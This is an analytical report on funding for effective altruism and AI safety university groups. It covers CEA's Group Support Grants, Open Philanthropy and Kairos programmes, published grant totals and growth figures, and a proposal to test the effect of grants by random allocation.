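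The Network for EA Support & Training (NEST), a new organisation founded by Matt Reardon and Sarah Bluhm, also plans to hire full-time organisers and to make grants of up to $20,000 for group expenses. It plans to concentrate on seven American and Canadian universities. In 2026 it was offering $90,000 to $110,000 for an on-site community builder to mentor student organisers and run events. The same money could pay roughly 14 to 17 American undergraduates for 10 hours a week over a 30-week year, at $21 an hour, the bottom of Open Philanthropy's old range. But the founders think the real shortage is of people with the knowledge and drive to do the job well.

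### AI safety groups and Kairos

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, stopped funding student organisers altogether when it closed its programme on 22 July 2025, according to its *University Group Funding*. It handed most AI safety groups to Kairos, which had grown out of CEA's support for such groups, because it thought organisers needed more active help than it could give.

Kairos combined funding with mentoring in its Pathfinder Fellowship. The programme gives each group $500 at first, then longer-term funding based on a budget that the organisers draft with their mentor. Experienced organisers who do not want a mentor can apply for money alone. Kairos expected to fund groups at about the level Open Philanthropy had, but most get a payment card with a spending cap instead of a transfer to someone's bank account.

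Kairos kept Open Philanthropy's policy on pay. It said at the launch that selected graduate students might receive stipends, and *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026) still listed stipends for graduate students only. Graduate students who run AI safety groups can therefore apply for pay that CEA does not generally offer to those who run EA groups. Undergraduates who run either kind of group are expected to volunteer.

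Kairos has far more money than it did at the handover. In 2026 it announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving to cover all its programmes for two years, and reported that Pathfinder had grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100. Kairos plans to spend some of the money on regional organisers, who would each serve several student groups.

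## What is known about amounts and results

CEA gave university groups about $330,000 in Group Support Grants in the 2022–23 academic year and about $122,000 in 2023–24. It does not appear to have published a total for any period after October 2024. A list of the grants, their median amount and the refusal rate also do not seem to be public. Most other published figures cover different spending, such as organisers' pay or the budget of CEA's own staff.

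| What is public | Who publishes it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for Group Support Grants | CEA | Several versions, up to October 2026 |
| Numbers of grants or of funded groups | CEA and Effective Ventures | April 2021 to October 2024, with gaps |
| Totals for Group Support Grants to university groups | CEA | August 2022 to October 2024 |
| Totals for the University Organizer Fellowship and for CEA's groups team | Open Philanthropy | 2022 to 2024 |
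| Individual grants from other programmes | CEA (Community Building Grants) and EA Funds | 2018 for CEA; public database launched in 2021–22 for EA Funds |

### Grants to university groups since 2022

The totals come from two reviews by the Centre for Effective Altruism's university groups team, one from September 2023 (for the first two periods below) and one from October 2024 (for the other two). The last column shows each total divided by the number of groups.

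| Period | Grants | Groups | Total | Average per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 – June 2023 | 120 | 91 | $329,809 | $3,624 |
| 1 July – 22 September 2023 | 24 | 24 | $47,537 | $1,981 |
| August 2023 – June 2024 | Not given | 52 | $122,077 | $2,348 |
| 1 July – 29 October 2024 | Not given | 23 | $41,163 | $1,790 |

The second and third rows overlap, and both academic years leave out July, when groups with September starts may well be applying. Even if CEA had made every grant in the second row in July 2023, its total for the twelve months to June 2024 would have been about $170,000, roughly half the figure for 2022–23. The decline also seems to have continued into the next autumn, when CEA granted less in 17 weeks than it had in 12 weeks a year earlier.

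CEA did not explain the fall. In September 2023 it said it had raised its bar for organisers on its mentoring programmes because less funding was available, and it may have done the same for grants. It also introduced vetting that month and left AI safety groups to Open Philanthropy, whose flexible funding for expenses may have drawn EA groups away from CEA too. The starting point may also have been unusually high, because in August 2022 the EA Infrastructure Fund's *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding* directed student groups to CEA and Open Philanthropy instead.

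In November 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism listed $2,000 to $8,000 a year as the usual amount for a university group, but the average for 2023–24 was near the bottom of that range. Some groups probably applied for only part of a year, which would lower the average. A median would be more useful to applicants, because a few expensive retreats can pull up the average.

The years since 2024 matter most, because the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) expected to make more grants once Open Philanthropy stopped funding EA groups. Neither CEA's *Apply now group support grants are back* (August 2025) nor its review of its growth in 2025 gives a total for these grants. CEA also says it gets too few applications, but outsiders cannot check this without knowing how many it receives. Later accounts and US tax filings from Effective Ventures, or CEA's own budgets, might contain a total.

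### Earlier counts

The available figures for 2021 and early 2022 cover the number of projects funded but not the amounts. The Centre for Effective Altruism funded 16 small group projects in the second quarter of 2021, then 39, 49 and 75 in the next three quarters. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* for the year to June 2022 reports "over 160" grants for small group projects.

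These are almost certainly the same grants. Both sources use the phrase "small group projects" and give books, technology and event costs as examples. The three quarters from July 2021 to March 2022 add up to 163, which fits "over 160". But the accounting year ran for another three months, so the trustees either used figures that stopped in March or rounded down a higher number.

Neither count covers only university groups. CEA listed its quarterly figures under broad support for groups, separately from its work with university groups, and the trustees did not say what kinds of group received the grants. The counts therefore do not show that university grants fell from over 160 in 2021–22 to 120 in 2022–23.

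### Open Philanthropy's larger sums

Open Philanthropy reported in April 2024 that it had recommended about $5.87 million to members of its University Organizer Fellowship since 2022. That is about 13 times the $452,000 in CEA's two academic-year totals, but most of the difference is probably due to the fellowship's wider scope, including organisers' pay and groups outside EA. Open Philanthropy named more than 100 places where it had funded groups, but did not say how much went to each or how much was spent on food, books and rooms.

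Open Philanthropy also funded CEA's groups team. Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — Groups Team Support (EVF USA)* records a $276,127 grant to the American arm of Effective Ventures in October 2023. It mentions a simultaneous grant to the British arm without giving the amount. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Groups Team Support (EVF, 2024)*, which reproduces Open Philanthropy's description, lists the next grant as £240,000 (about $323,000) to the British arm in September 2024.

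These grants supported a whole team, so they do not show how much CEA passed on to students. When a reader asked about the university groups team's spending in 2024, CEA said the team's largest cost was staff, followed by group grants, and then retreats, internships and payments to mentors. The wider groups team also worked with city and national groups.

### Grants that outsiders can look up

CEA was more open about its first Community Building Grants. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2018) announced 22 offers worth $623,000 and published a table showing each grant's length and the number of people it would pay. It wanted the EA community and potential funders to be able to judge each grant's success. The grants averaged about $28,000 and nearly all of them paid for people's time, so there was more reason to account for each one than for a $2,000 budget for snacks and books.

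In the year to June 2022, EA Funds launched a public database of its grants to make its grantmaking more transparent. One entry, copied by Longterm Wiki (2026), records a grant of $239,200 for a co-working space for the EA group at the University of California, Los Angeles. It names the recipient and describes the events planned for autumn 2023. The grant was almost twice the total CEA gave to the 52 groups it funded in 2023–24.

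The database is a poor guide to student group funding overall, because the EA Infrastructure Fund stopped supporting most of these groups in 2022. EA Funds became part of CEA in 2025, so CEA now runs one programme that lists its grants and another that does not.

### Should CEA publish more?

Commenting on the October 2024 review, a reader called Jason asked for the university groups team's total spending. Jason argued that the figure could help small donors judge whether the work was cost-effective, show people planning similar projects how good theirs would need to be to attract money, and inform the debate about how much CEA should favour elite universities. CEA replied with its list of largest costs. It later apologised for the delay in giving a fuller answer, which it still planned to give but had not prioritised.

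Addressing Jason's last point would require a breakdown by university as well as a total. In a comment on the pilot programme announced by CEA Groups Team and colleagues, the team's head, Joris Pijpers, estimated that the team had spent about 20% of its time since May 2024 on the ten pilot universities and at least 30% on broad support. There is no equivalent breakdown for money.

CEA's replies suggest no obstacle other than staff time. In February 2026 readers also asked it to resume updating its public dashboard of programme statistics, and CEA said other evaluation and engineering work had taken priority. Privacy would be another reason for caution, although CEA did not mention it in these exchanges. Most groups receive their grants in a personal bank account, so a list of recipients would often name students and show how much money they were holding. Leaving out the names might not help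 much at a university where only one person runs the group.

Neither objection is a strong reason against publishing four numbers a year: applications, approvals, and the total and median amounts. These numbers wouldn't identify anyone, and CEA should already have most of the data because every applicant submits a budget. A refusal rate would be especially useful to applicants, who currently have only the interview pass rate of about three quarters. That rate leaves out groups that CEA turned down over their budgets.

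The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is moving the evaluation of Community Building Grants, which fund city and national groups, to EA Funds during 2026. The money from Coefficient Giving will stay separate from the EA Infrastructure Fund's. CEA admitted that the 11 groups on the programme would have less contact with their grantmaker and know less about how it makes decisions. As a result, good ideas could go unfunded and more decisions could come as an unpleasant surprise, which CEA acknowledged had happened before. CEA did not say whether the grants would appear in EA Funds' public database, where outsiders might learn more about them.

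### What happened to groups in 2025

CEA's best recent evidence on results is a set of counts it published in February 2026. They cover the pilot groups and the groups in its "scalable support" programme, which get help that CEA can offer widely, such as mentoring. CEA rounded the counts for the scalable support groups. The growth rates below are recalculated from the counts.

| People counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
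|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable support: attendees at introductory events | ~1,000 | ~1,500 | 50% |
| Scalable support: graduates of introductory fellowships | ~650 | ~700 | 8% |
| Scalable support: highly engaged members | ~200 | ~275 | 38% |
| Pilot: attendees at introductory events | 205 | 638 | 211% |
| Pilot: graduates of introductory fellowships | 113 | 235 | 108% |
| Pilot: highly engaged members | 36 | 84 | 133% |

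CEA reported much higher growth for three of these rows. It gave 135% for highly engaged members in scalable support and, in the pilot, 209% for graduates and 233% for highly engaged members. It seems to have given the 2025 figure as a percentage of the 2024 figure. For example, the pilot went from 36 highly engaged members to 84, which is 233% of 36 but an increase of 133%.

The corrected figures still show substantial growth, most of all in attendance. The number of fellowship graduates grew more slowly. In scalable support, there were 65 graduates for every 100 people at introductory events in 2024 and 47 in 2025, while in the pilot the figure fell from 55 to 37. These lower ratios don't necessarily mean that the fellowships got worse, because groups that advertise more widely will attract more people with only a passing interest.

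CEA wants each group in the pilot to produce at least 50 fellowship graduates and eight new highly engaged people a year by 2026–27. If the pilot still had ten groups in 2025, they averaged about 24 graduates each, less than half the target, and eight highly engaged members. Those eight could include members who were already highly engaged the year before, so the groups may have missed the second target too.

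It's also unclear how much the label "highly engaged" means. In its *Retrospective* on the autumn 2022 mentoring round, the Centre for Effective Altruism said it was satisfied with how many such people new groups had produced, but that its definition did not properly measure what it cared about. In 2018 it had planned to judge Community Building Grants more concretely, by how many group members reached the interview stage for internships or graduate programmes in priority areas, and later by how many went on to work in those areas. It recognised that this could tempt organisers to push people into unsuitable jobs.

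### Why the growth cannot be credited to the grants

CEA supported more groups in 2025 than in 2024, so its totals could have risen even if no individual group had grown. The pilot groups also had earlier mentoring, planning retreats and workshops. CEA says it revived several of them, including Stanford's, and starting from a low base made rapid growth easier. None of the counts separates groups that received a grant from groups that did not.

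CEA said its growth figures do not yet include an estimate of what would have happened without its programmes. In 2023 it reported that early data on donation pledges and careers advice calls seemed to justify the cost of its mentoring programmes, but warned that it was hard to know what participants would have done anyway. It published no such estimate for Group Support Grants. In January 2026 a new staff member began building an evaluation function, with career changes and donations as a priority.

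CEA could test whether funding helps groups by taking applications it considered equally good, funding half of them at random, and comparing attendance and the number of fellowship graduates a year later. Simply comparing funded groups with unfunded ones would not settle the question, because energetic organisers are more likely to apply and to pass the interview.

The number of groups would limit how small an effect such a test could detect. Suppose CEA split 60 similar groups into two halves, and groups produced an average of ten graduates a year with a standard deviation of eight. The difference between the two halves' averages would have a standard error of 8 × √(2/30), or about 2.1 graduates. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, the true effect would need to be about 2.8 times that, or nearly six graduates per group. Few people would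 expect snacks and posters to increase a group's graduates by more than half. With 240 groups, which CEA could reach only by pooling several years, the test could detect an effect of about three graduates per group.

Retreat funding would be the most practical to test first. CEA already funds only some retreats, so if it chose among borderline requests by lottery, few groups would lose money they could have counted on. The test would still take several years, because CEA probably funds too few retreats each year for a shorter one.

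CEA could make an easier but weaker comparison using the 2025 pause. It could compare attendance at the groups that had to start a term without a new grant with their attendance in the same term in 2024, and with attendance at groups elsewhere that had funding throughout. There may be only a handful of groups that started without a new grant, and some will have had money left from earlier grants.
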